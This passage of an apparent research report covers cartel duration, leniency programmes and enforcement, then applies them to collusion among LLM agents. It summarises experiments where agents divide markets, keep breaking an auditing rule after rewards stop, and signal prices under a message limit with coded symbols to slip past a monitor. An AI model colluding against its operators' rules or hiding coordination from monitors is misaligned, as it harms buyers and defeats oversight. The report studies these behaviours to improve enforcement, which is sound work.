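Leniency also affects whether a member stays in a cartel or leaves. In the earlier worked example, a member stayed if its discount factor δ was at least 0.56. Suppose amnesty is partial, and a member that confesses still expects to pay damages worth 2. Leaving is then worth 2 less, and the threshold falls to (15 − 2 − 10)/(15 − 2 − 6), or 0.43. A member with δ = 0.5 would therefore leave under complete amnesty but stay under partial amnesty. Levenstein and Suslow cite work by Giancarlo Spagnolo showing that partial amnesty can make collusion easier for a similar reason.

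The organic peroxides cartel began in 1971 and went through a period of tension around 1992. Akzo and another member, PC, considered this the end of one cartel and the start of a second, while Atochem described it as a time when the agreement did not work well. Splitting this case in two would only lower the sample's mean duration from 8.1 to 8.0 years. But it would turn one very long spell into one of about 21 years and a shorter one, and add another natural death to a group of only 32.

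### What discovered cartels reveal about the others

All 81 cartels are in the data because an authority eventually discovered them. Levenstein and Suslow think their average duration is too high, because a short-lived cartel can disappear before anyone notices it. Others have argued that the average for discovered cartels is too low, because discovery cuts a cartel's life short.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration* (2017), examined both arguments with a model of how cartels form, end and come to light. The same number of cartels form each year. A running cartel collapses with probability λ, and authorities discover an active cartel with probability ρ. They may also discover a cartel in the year of its collapse. A cartel survives the year only if it escapes both collapse and discovery, so its yearly probability of ending is

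1 − (1 − λ)(1 − ρ),

and its expected duration is one divided by this number.

If λ and ρ are the same for every cartel, both arguments are wrong. Suppose λ is 10 per cent and ρ is 5 per cent, and that ρ also applies to cartels that have just collapsed. Of 1,000 new cartels, 145 end in the first year, and authorities discover 50 of these. In the second year, 124 of the remaining 855 end, and authorities discover 43 of these. Authorities discover about a third of the cartels that end at each age, so the discovered cartels are a fair sample of all cartels. The average life is 6.9 years both for discovered cartels and for all cartels. Discovery shortens both averages by the same amount.

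However, durations alone cannot show how much of the 14.5 per cent comes from collapse and how much from discovery. If λ were 5 per cent and ρ were 10 per cent, the yearly probability of ending would still be 14.5 per cent and the durations would be the same, but authorities would find 69 per cent of all cartels instead of 34 per cent.

The 13 to 17 per cent that Bryant and Eckard reported for US cartels in 1991 is the yearly chance that a cartel ends, either because it is caught or because it collapses on its own. It is therefore only an upper limit on the chance of getting caught, though many later papers cite it as the chance itself. Harrington and Wei admit that one of them made this mistake too.

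Bias returns when cartels differ from each other. In each of the invented examples below, half of the cartels last 10.3 years on average and the other half last 3.5 years. The examples differ only in why the second half end sooner.

| Longer-lived half | Shorter-lived half | Mean duration, all cartels | Mean duration, discovered cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% collapse, 5% discovery | 25% collapse, 5% discovery | 6.9 years | 8.5 years |
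| 5% collapse, 5% discovery | 5% collapse, 25% discovery | 6.9 years | 6.0 years |

In the first row, authorities discover only 17 per cent of the unstable cartels, because most collapse first, compared with 51 per cent of the stable ones. The average duration of discovered cartels is therefore higher than the average for all cartels. In the second row, the short-lived cartels are short-lived because they are easy to find. Authorities discover 87 per cent of them, so the average is too low. The direction of the bias depends on whether cartels differ more in how easily they collapse or in how easily authorities find them. If every collapsing cartel were discovered, perhaps because its members rushed to confess, there would be no bias.

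Harrington and Wei estimated the model from 224 US cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985, mostly before the modern leniency programme. These cartels lasted 5.8 years on average. They could not estimate every part of the model from the data alone, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. They estimate that a cartel had a 17.4 per cent chance of ending each year, with a range of roughly 14 to 20 per cent. The average duration of discovered cartels was probably within 10 per cent of the average for all cartels.

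The estimate is reassuring, but it relies on assumptions about how λ and ρ vary between cartels, and it covers only the US before about 1986. Other researchers, using a different model, estimated that legal cartels in Finland had just a 4 per cent chance of ending each year. Legal cartels had no reason to fear discovery, though they probably differed from secret ones in other ways too.

The same method yielded almost no information when applied to cartels that formed between 1985 and 2004. The records stopped in 2004, so the longest-lived of these cartels were missing. To check this explanation, Harrington and Wei removed the 43 cartels that had lasted more than ten years from the older data, and that data became uninformative too. Dropping nearly half of the older cartels regardless of length made little difference. This kind of estimate therefore depends disproportionately on long-lived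 cartels.

### How a leniency programme changes the sample

When a new policy makes collusion riskier, the average duration of discovered cartels may rise at first. In Harrington and Chang's model, the least stable cartels break up as soon as the policy starts, so the cartels that authorities discover afterward come from the more stable ones that remain. The average falls in the longer run because the greater risk of detection also shortens the lives of the more stable cartels.

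Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, tested this prediction on 126 EU cartels. The EU introduced leniency in 1996 and made immunity automatic for the first member to report in 2002. Cartels that ended before the 2002 reform lasted 87 months, averaged over half-year periods. The average was 121 months in the first four years after the reform and 97 months in the next three. It rose and then fell as predicted, but only 33 cartels in the sample ended after the reform.

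Zhou's other comparison is less convincing because it sorts cartels by both start and end date. Cartels that began before July 1996 and ended after February 2002 lasted 190 months on average, while the five that began after February 2002 averaged 31. But any cartel in the first group must have lasted at least 67 months, and since the sample stops in April 2008, none in the second could have lasted more than about 73. The first group would have a longer average even if leniency had no effect. Zhou's regression also defines the policy period by the date on which a cartel ended, so its very large estimate of the short-run effect probably has the same problem.

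Zhou used US data to study the long-run effect, because few EU cartels had formed since the reform, and reports that the results fit the theory. Other evidence is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels caught after 1998 had lasted longer than those caught between 1995 and 1998, as the model predicts. Two earlier studies of EU leniency, by Brenner and by De, found no support for the model. *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil* (Burnier da Silveira, 2025) reports that a study of Korean cartels even linked leniency with shorter durations soon after its introduction.

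*Market structure and cartel duration* (Swoboda, 2018) examines 127 cartels that the European Commission fined between 2001 and 2017. Leniency applications had become the main way that EU cartels came to light, revealing 68 per cent of the sample, and the Commission found the rest itself. The leniency cases had lasted 84 months on average, not much longer than the 80 months for the others, unlike Levenstein and Suslow's long-lived amnesty cases.

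Different factors made leniency applications and detection by the Commission more likely. Members were less likely to apply for leniency when their industry had falling prices or excess capacity, and more likely when they faced powerful buyers. The Commission was more likely to detect cartels that had a leader or met through an industry association. These results are tentative because the Commission had found only 41 of the cartels by itself and the full model had 15 features. Swoboda also warns that members may claim their cartel had already ended when the authority arrived. A reported "natural death" before an investigation may therefore not have happened.

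### What carries over to AI agents

The selection problem also affects any platform that learns about collusion among its agents through audits. If the arrangements it finds have lasted ten weeks on average, it cannot tell from this how many it has missed. To find out, it could plant pairs of agents that it knows to be colluding in the markets under audit and count how many the auditors catch. This would give an estimate of ρ if the planted pairs were about as hard to detect as real ones. When a platform starts a new audit programme, the average age of the arrangements it catches may rise at first, even if the programme works.

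A simulation avoids the selection problem because it records every run, including those that an audit would have missed. It can also settle questions that the cartel data leave open. For example, a researcher could randomly give half of the colluding pairs a compensation scheme to test whether the scheme itself makes collusion last longer. But simulations that stop early miss the long spells of collusion, and Harrington and Wei's results suggest that this is a serious problem.

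The durations of human cartels in years can't be applied to AI agents. They vary widely even among human cartels, with a mean of 4 years and a median of only 1 in Burnier da Silveira's sample of 120 Brazilian cases. An agent that sets prices every few minutes goes through more rounds in a week than most cartels did in their whole existence. Nobody has shown whether the lifetime of collusion between agents depends on rounds, calendar time or how often operators change the models.

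The findings on financial trouble and the threat of prison also apply differently to AI agents. An agent has no debts, so its patience depends on its instructions and training, and its operator's financial trouble matters only if the operator changes these. An agent also cannot go to prison, a threat that gave cartel managers a strong personal reason to confess. Operators can be fined, but leniency works on people who know they are colluding. An operator whose agent has learned to keep prices high without any agreement may not know there is anything to report.

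## Measuring what enforcement does

Enforcement can make collusion rarer by stopping new arrangements from forming or by ending those that already exist. Suppose that in each round a pair of agents that is not colluding starts with probability f, and a colluding pair stops with probability h. Over time, the pairs that start come to balance the pairs that stop, and the share colluding settles at

share = f / (f + h).

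If collusion forms at rate f = 0.10 and ends at rate h = 0.05, two thirds of pairs are colluding at any time. Halving f or doubling h lowers that share to a half, so an experiment that only compares the amount of collusion with and without enforcement cannot distinguish the two effects. Only a change in h alters how long an arrangement lasts, and to measure that change, a researcher has to let collusion form and then intervene.

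Most experiments with LLM agents instead announce the rules and sanctions before the first round, so their results are mainly about f.

### Fines from the first round

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures against collusion, a written rule and a system of sanctions. In each round, two firms run by LLMs decided how much of each of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose (Cournot competition). Firms can collude in such a market by dividing it, with each making mostly one good and leaving the other to its rival.

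One group of firms had no rule against collusion. A second group's instructions forbade collusion and market division, but nothing enforced the ban. A third group faced a program that watched the public output figures for signs of market division. The program first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to normal output. Every round, they saw a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover.

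Each group had 90 runs, split equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each run received a score from 0 to 4 for how far the firms had divided the market compared with the competitive level.

| | No rule | Written rule | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

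Sanctions lowered the mean score in all six pairings. The written rule lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. Sanctions deter collusion if

pS ≥ C − N,

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the loss that follows, and C − N is the extra profit from colluding instead of competing. In the worked example from the start of the report, C − N was 4, so a sanction that strikes half the time would have to cost at least 8. A written rule with no consequences has S = 0.

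Each run has a single score, so the result does not show whether firms under sanctions never divided the market or divided it and then stopped. Both probably happened. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average, so in most runs the firms had already done something that looked like market division. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, which suggests that a first fine often did not end the conduct, though some fines may have been false alarms. The program kept a dated log of every sanction, so a new analysis of the same runs could estimate how soon the conduct stopped after one.

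The score may also overstate how well the sanctions worked, because the program and the score used the same two measures, concentration and specialisation. A firm that spread its production just enough to avoid a fine would look less collusive even if it had found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds. Total profit was 16 per cent lower under sanctions than with no rule, but the fines account for some of the drop.

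### Monitored messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested monitoring in a market with five LLM buyers and five LLM sellers. Each lot was worth $100 to a buyer and $80 to a seller, so the competitive price was $90. In each of 30 rounds, the traders posted offers and the sellers could message each other.

In the monitored sessions, the instructions warned sellers from the start that they would lose their trading licence if caught colluding. Another LLM read all their messages and scored them from 1 to 4 for collusion. After the first score of 4, every seller was permanently limited to five-character messages. Some sellers kept signalling within the limit, using "~" for holding the price and "↓" for lowering it.

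| | Mean trade price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 |
| Monitoring | $86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 |
| Pressure for profit | $96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 |
| Monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 |

In a message, the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins. Under this pressure, monitoring made practically no difference to the price.

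Even the results without pressure provide little evidence about ending collusion. The unmonitored price was so close to $90 that there was hardly any price collusion to end, although the sellers did try to coordinate. The effect of the warning is also hard to separate from that of the message limit. Agrawal and colleagues report that coordination declined in later rounds, when the limit had usually taken effect. To isolate the limit's effect, they could have restricted messages in a random half of the sessions where sellers were already coordinating.

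### Intervening after collusion has formed

Cahyono used this kind of design in *Sticky Collusion*, his October 2026 preprint. He let pairs of agents start colluding, saved each pair's complete history, and resumed from it several times, changing one thing each time. Each pair therefore serves as its own comparison.

In each episode, both agents decide whether a Python function meets its specification, exchange evidence, and accept or reject each other's work. The messages are too short for the complete log that the rule requires, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. Each correct acceptance or rejection earns both agents 10 points. Since the work is usually right, accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. An episode counts as collusive when both agents accept.

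Cahyono treated collusion as formed once a pair had accepted each other's work twice. He saved 15 histories for each of three models and ran 1,325 continuations and comparison runs, starting from either these histories or fresh pairs. The table gives the percentage of episodes that were collusive after each change. The penalty runs lasted up to four episodes and the others up to five.

| Change | Reward | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
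|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Continues | 78 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty, unexplained | Continues | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with audit message | Continues | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced | Continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both agents replaced | Continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Agents not told that the reward stopped | Stopped | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Agents told that the reward stopped | Stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
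| One agent replaced | Stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both memories wiped | Stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Past messages deleted | Stopped | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Private reflections deleted | Stopped | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons for verdicts deleted | Stopped | 26 | 99 | 100 |

Fresh pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of their ten episodes, so the reward was necessary to start collusion but not to keep it going. Telling the agents that the reward had stopped reduced collusion for GPT-6-Luna, but not consistently across histories. Also removing the goal of maximising reward from its instructions made no further difference. One DeepSeek agent wrote in its private reasoning: "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It apparently saw acceptance as the protocol.

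Collusion that began with an explicit agreement was just as persistent. Five of the Gemini pairs and four of the DeepSeek pairs had agreed in their messages to waive the rule, and all nine colluded in every episode after the reward stopped, whether or not they were told it had stopped.

Habit alone is unlikely to explain why the agents kept accepting. To test this, Cahyono took histories from before any collusion, which were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. Nearly every agent accepted at once, so the habit of rejecting did not carry over to the new rule.

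### Why the penalty did little and the audit message did more

The penalty took 10 points from an agent for each acceptance without the complete log, which was too little to make collusion unprofitable. If both agents have done their work correctly and both accept, each earns 20 points and loses 10, for a net gain of 10. If both reject, each earns nothing. Even if the penalty is always applied, the condition above is not met, because S is 10 and C − N is 20. An agent that considers only its own verdict gains 10 points and loses 10 by accepting, so it has no reason to change. The weak response is therefore poor evidence that fines do not work on formed collusion.

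The audit message came with the same penalty but named the violation. GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell in all 15 histories. The 19 per cent corresponds to 11 collusive episodes, and 11 pairs colluded at least once, so no pair colluded twice, as one would expect if pairs stopped as soon as they had seen the message. Since the financial incentive was the same in both versions, naming the violation seems to have made the difference. The message had much less effect on the other two models. For each of them, 12 of 15 pairs colluded in all of the remaining episodes or all but one.

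### Replacing an agent

With the reward stopped, replacing one agent with a fresh agent of the same model ended the pair's collusion every time, because the new agent always rejected unverified work. The old agent still accepted it in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. When Cahyono told the old GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner, the figure stayed at 73 per cent, and none mentioned the change in the reasons for their verdicts.

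A log that records only joint conduct would show that collusion had ended, but not that one agent was still breaking the rule. The operator would then be unprepared for collusion to resume. If the reward is still in place, the newcomer learns to accept, and collusion resumes as soon as it does.

| Runs in which collusion re-formed within five episodes | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
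| One agent replaced | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Both agents replaced | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion still re-formed in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model. For every combination of models, it re-formed more often than collusion formed between two fresh agents of the same models. The rate varied considerably with the newcomer's model. With a GPT-6-Luna agent kept in place, for example, collusion re-formed in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer and in 6 of 15 with a Gemini newcomer.

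### Memory and repair

In the results above, deleting only part of the memory often left collusion in place, and which part mattered depended on the model. With Gemini, how collusion began also mattered. After Cahyono deleted the messages, pairs that had made an explicit agreement still colluded in 96 per cent of episodes, compared with 22 per cent for the other pairs. The agreement had probably left traces elsewhere in memory.

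The pilot that limited GPT-6-Luna's memory after the reward stopped used five histories. With full memory, pairs colluded in 72 per cent of both the first five episodes and the next five. With a memory of five episodes, the figures were 24 per cent and zero, and with a memory of two episodes, collusion stopped at once. With the five-episode memory, an operator might mistakenly credit the delayed ending to something else it did that week.

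When Cahyono let colluding agents see the complete logs, they rejected almost all of the faulty work he planted, as described in the first section. That test lasted three episodes and measured something different from the rest of the table, because accepting work after reading the whole log is not a violation.

A pilot on GPT-6-Luna suggests the same. Cahyono replaced the impossible rule with one the agents could follow, which let them accept a partner's work only if the partner quoted the last line of its test output. Colluding agents supplied the line in 55 of 60 cases and rejected the partner's work in the other five, so they had not become careless about rules in general. This gives operators a reason to check whether agents can comply with a rule before adding penalties for breaking it.

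### What the experiment implies for hazards

Stopping the reward lowers f to about zero in this game, since unrewarded pairs never begin to collude. But it barely changes h, at least within five episodes. An operator that removes the incentive will therefore prevent new arrangements, but most existing ones may continue.

Replacing one agent ends the spell by definition, because a new member means a new spell. But it can also raise f, because the remaining agent is already willing to accept. If re-formation happens at a constant rate, the figures for GPT-6-Luna imply that f is about 13 per cent per episode with one agent replaced and 3 per cent with both replaced. If an operator discovers collusion after four episodes on average (h = 0.25) and always replaces one agent, the formula above implies that a pair would spend about 34 per cent of its time colluding. Always replacing both would reduce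 this to about 10 per cent. With DeepSeek, replacing both would be no better than replacing one, since fresh pairs began colluding almost immediately.

However, the published percentages are not hazards, because a pair that fails to collude in one episode has not necessarily stopped for good. GPT-6-Luna pairs failed to collude in 22 per cent of episodes even when nothing had changed, and they often resumed. In the memory pilot, two of the five pairs with full memory colluded in the second episode and all five in the fifth. A rule that treated any lapse as the end of collusion would have recorded most of these spells as ending too early. If the rule allowed lapses of five episodes, a study that follows pairs for only five could not confirm that any spell had ended, even for pairs with wiped memories.

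The short follow-up also limits what the highest figures show. DeepSeek pairs colluded in all 75 episodes (15 spells of five episodes each) after they were told that the reward had stopped. If each spell had a 4 per cent chance of ending in each episode, all 15 would still last five episodes about 5 per cent of the time. So the data cannot rule out a chance of nearly 4 per cent per episode, in which case collusion would last about 25 episodes on average. That is long compared with the experiment but could be short for an agent that completes hundreds of tasks a day.

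To estimate directly how enforcement changes the hazard of collusion ending, one could resume each saved history both with and without a sanction and follow it until collusion ended or a much later cut-off. The sanctions in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment would suit this design well. One could let firms divide the market for 20 rounds with no rule, then switch on the sanctions program in half of the runs.

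### How far the findings extend

Cahyono's main results come from one game, in which breaking the rule is a sensible response to an impossible demand. He also used only pairs that began colluding within ten rewarded episodes. Slower pairs might stop colluding more easily, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is.

In a pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, collusion again continued after the reward ended without notice, in 12 of 25 episodes. But when Cahyono told the agents that the reward had stopped, they colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes, and after the audit message they colluded in 1 of 20. These figures come from just five histories, but they suggest that whether collusion persists after an explicit notice could depend on the task.

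Cahyono's attempts to repeat the experiment in markets failed. In a two-seller pricing market based on Fish and colleagues' set-up, three of five pairs settled at collusive prices. They stayed within the collusive range in all 30 later observations when he changed nothing, and in 9 of 30 after he replaced one seller. But the new seller tended to start above the monopoly price, so the replacement ended collusion, as he defined it, by making prices even higher. A platform that checked only whether coordination had stopped would count this as a success.

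He also tried Agrawal and colleagues' auction. All five sellers asked the same price and kept to it for the remaining ten rounds, even after he wiped their memories, because they could read the record of past trades. Each seller could trade only one lot per round, so none of them stood to gain by undercutting the others. An experiment can show whether enforcement restores competition only if the agents would compete in that market when they weren't colluding.

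### Getting agents to report each other

A member's report could help operators find collusion that they cannot see from outside. In the scheme described in *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each agent pays a deposit, D, when it joins the system. The first member of a colluding group of n agents to make a valid report receives the other members' deposits, or (n − 1)D. An agent that expects to earn 3,000 by colluding with two others would do better to report if D is above 1,500. Reports are anonymous, to protect the reporting agent from punishment by the other members. To discourage false accusations, the agent must also put up a second deposit, which it loses if its report proves wrong.

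Liu and colleagues simulated ten LLM agents taking tasks from a shared pool, where some could collude by reserving tasks for each other or blocking other agents' access. All of them colluded when there was no deposit. With the models' randomness set to zero, a deposit of 1,000 was enough to stop collusion with Gemini-3.1-pro, and 2,000 was enough with DeepSeek-V3.2. Removing anonymity at a deposit of 1,000 raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63 to 85 per cent.

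The threat of losing the deposit seems to account for most of the fall in collusion. With GPT-5.4 and a deposit of 500, the collusion rate was 67 per cent without a reward for reporting and 53 per cent with one, compared with 100 per cent with no deposit. Collusion also fell at a much smaller deposit than the theory requires. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the deposit must equal half the profit from all tasks to guarantee that reporting pays more than colluding. With 1,000 tasks that pay 100 each, that would be 50,000 before costs. The models may have responded to the prospect of a loss without working out which option paid more.

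Like the studies of fines and monitoring, this one mostly concerns whether collusion forms. Liu and colleagues also simulated what happens after a report, and the share of tasks completed returned to its normal level of about 70 per cent. But they appear to have chosen in advance which agent would report, so those runs do not show that an agent would choose to report. The scheme also gives no reward for a report made after the collusion has begun to cause damage. This stops members from profiting from both the collusion and the report, but it gives members of an established arrangement no reason to come forward, whereas human leniency programmes reward members of old cartels for confessing.

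Idowu and colleagues include leniency and whistleblowing among the human anti-collusion measures that could be adapted for AI agents, along with sanctions, monitoring, changes to market design, and governance. Leniency for agents is still a proposal. An operator might, for example, promise not to reset an agent that reveals a collusive arrangement. To test whether this ends collusion that has already formed, a researcher could make the offer to a random half of saved colluding pairs. Endings that follow a report should have their own category, as with human leniency.

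Asking agents about their partners may sometimes be enough to expose collusion. In another of Cahyono's pilots, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents after each episode whether their partner had sent the complete log, and told them that the partner would lose 10 points if they said "no". Agents in colluding pairs had accepted the work in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none lied to protect its partner. Only the partner's reward was at risk, so the pilot doesn't show that agents would incriminate themselves if they stood to lose points. But an operator could try asking, with little effort, before building a system of deposits and rewards.

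### RealPage: enforcement in a real market

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords across the United States. Landlords who should compete with each other used the same software, and the US Department of Justice (DOJ) alleged that this replaced competition with coordination. Landlords could decline the recommendations. The case does not involve LLM agents that learned to collude.

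The DOJ and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. According to The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025), RealPage may no longer use real-time confidential data to recommend rents, and any non-public data used to train the software must be at least a year old. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* describes the restriction more broadly, as a ban on using confidential and non-public information to help landlords set rents. On either account, the settlement limits the information behind the recommendations, but competing landlords can keep using the same software.

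A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The state's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that North Carolina's own case was continuing. In a separate class action by renters, 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay a total of $359.9 million, and a Tennessee court gave final approval on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. Those companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. The renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue.

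It is not established whether rents have fallen as a result of any of this. The class settlement divides the money among renters using estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market. These are estimates of how much renters overpaid during the alleged collusion, not of how rents changed afterwards. If the estimates are right and enforcement worked, rents should fall by roughly that much relative to what they would otherwise have been. A fall at the lower end of the range would be easy to miss among ordinary changes in rent.

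Researchers can estimate the effect of enforcement by comparing how rents changed afterwards in buildings that had used the software and in similar buildings that had not. If rents rose by 1 per cent in the first group and 4 per cent in the second, the estimate would be that enforcement reduced rent growth by 3 percentage points. This might be an underestimate, because landlords without the software may also have charged more while their competitors' rents were high, and lowered their rents when those fell.

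The date of enforcement is also uncertain. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, separately agreed to stop using RealPage to set rents, and several cities banned rent-setting software. The governors of California and New York signed laws against it in October 2025, before the DOJ settlement. RealPage or its customers may have changed their practices before these measures took effect. Because the dates are staggered, a researcher could compare rents in places that acted early with rents in places that acted later or not at all. The same comparison would test a claim by RealPage's lawyer, quoted by The MortgagePoint, that the company's past use of non-public data led to lower rents.

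## Measuring what defection does

When a member of a collusive arrangement cuts its price, the cut may end the arrangement, or the members may be colluding again a few rounds later. The hazard of ending by defection therefore has two parts:

hazard = q × r,

where q is the chance that a member defects in a given round and r is the chance that joint conduct does not resume within the tolerance. Suppose members defect in 4 per cent of rounds. If half of the defections are final, the hazard is 2 per cent per round and an arrangement lasts 50 rounds on average. If only one in forty is final, it lasts 1,000.

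A researcher can estimate r by forcing a member to cut its price and watching what follows. Forced cuts provide no information about q, because q depends on whether agents would cut their prices unprompted.

### Forced price cuts among Q-learners

Calvano et al. (2020) ran the best-known test of this kind. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners until their strategies stopped changing, by which time most pairs charged well above the competitive price. Then, for one period, they made one seller charge whatever price would earn it the most in that period. For a pair charging 1.78, this meant a cut of roughly 10 per cent. After that, both sellers followed their learned strategies again.

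In the period after a seller in such a pair was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price by 13 per cent, to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The defector moved to nearly the same price, which meant raising its price after a large cut and lowering it further after a small one. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The episode cost the defector 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit, or 0.6 to 0.8 of one period's profit at a discount factor of 0.95. More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

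The price cuts almost never ended the collusion, so r is close to zero for these agents. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices would return to their usual level from all 225 possible pairs of prices. Prices recovered similarly after a cut lasting five periods.

Calvano et al. never observed a grim trigger, in which agents answer an undercut with permanent low prices. They explain that Q-learners try random prices while they learn, so one eventually undercuts the other. A pair using a grim trigger would then have kept prices low until random experiments by both happened to raise them again. Training therefore favours strategies that can restart collusion. LLM agents that set prices from instructions have had no such training against each other, so the Q-learners' recovery rate may not apply to them.

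Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival *raises* its price, which suggests that prices are drifting back to a resting point and that the cuts are not punishment. Calvano et al. partly answer this objection by showing that, after a small forced cut, both sellers go below the price the defector had just charged. Prices that were simply drifting back would not overshoot like this. The dispute matters little for the value of r, since prices recover under either explanation.

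A more serious limit is that the strategies were fixed by the time of the test. An agent that kept learning might change its strategy after a series of price cuts, and a test with one forced cut cannot show this. Punishments were also longer and generally harsher with three or four sellers than with two, so a tolerance chosen for pairs could make continuing collusion in larger groups look as if it had ended.

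### When a defection may go unnoticed

The condition for staying in the first section assumed that the other member always notices a defection. Keppo and colleagues extend it to a rival that notices with probability ρ. If the rival notices, both sellers charge the competitive price for ever. Otherwise they carry on as before. A member then stays if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [ρN + (1 − ρ)C],

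which simplifies to

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)].

With D = 15, C = 10 and N = 6, as before, the threshold rises as detection gets worse.

| Chance that the rival notices (ρ) | Patience needed to stay (δ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 |

The relevant ρ is the rival's. When one seller has excellent data and its rival has poor data, the seller with excellent data has more reason to defect, because its rival is less likely to catch it.

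A member that undercuts once without being noticed will presumably do it again. The threshold is the same for a member that plans to keep undercutting until its rival notices, which takes 1/ρ rounds on average. With ρ = 0.1, the price war starts about ten rounds after the undercutting began. A log should record when each started, because a coder who sees only the price war may attribute it to something else that happened that week.

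In the model, price wars start only when somebody cheats. In Green and Porter's model, they break out even though nobody cheats. Real agents with poor data could face both kinds of price war.

### Which sellers sustain high prices

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions, and several others, on LLM agents. Their main agent was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each round, it received its own prices, sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, usually its rivals' prices too, and the plan it had written the round before. It did not receive the demand formula or the length of the game. Its instructions set a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (myopic).

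Each condition had ten runs. A run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of the lowest for 100 rounds. The table gives price elevation as Keppo and colleagues report it, relative to a competitive price of $1.47.

| Sellers | Price | Elevation | Average rounds until the run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
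| One with rival's prices, one without | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| LLM and Q-learner that no longer learns | $1.51 | 2% | 1,000 (limit) |
| LLM and Q-learner that still learns | $1.58 | 8% | 1,000 (limit) |
| 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 1,000 (limit) |

In the three conditions where runs reached the limit, the price is the average of the *lowest* price in round 1,000, which makes them look somewhat more competitive than the others.

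**Patience.** Prices stayed 10 per cent above the competitive level when a patient seller faced a myopic one, although in theory the two cannot collude because the myopic seller always gains by undercutting. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the myopic one $1.60. By their demand formula, the myopic agent's best price was about $1.55, but cutting its price to that level would have raised its profit by only 1 per cent. An agent that has to learn demand by trial and error could easily miss such a small gain. The remaining price elevation may be due more to this than to any collusion.

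The seller that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at $1.60. The better-informed seller tried a higher price, got no response, and ended up at $1.55, close to the $1.53 that would have earned it the most in a single round. Under the detection condition, this seller is the more tempted of the two. But the $1.60 price was undefended from the beginning, so the run shows collusion failing to form rather than a defection ending it.

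Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learners in pairs, then matched each with an LLM. These mixed pairs failed to collude. They attribute the failure to the difference between the algorithms, which they say leaves the Q-learner unable to interpret the LLM's signals. Unfamiliarity could also explain it, because each Q-learner had fitted its strategy to its old partner. Matching Q-learners from different pairs would help to separate the two explanations. If those Q-learners also failed to collude, the difference in algorithm might have little to do with the failure.

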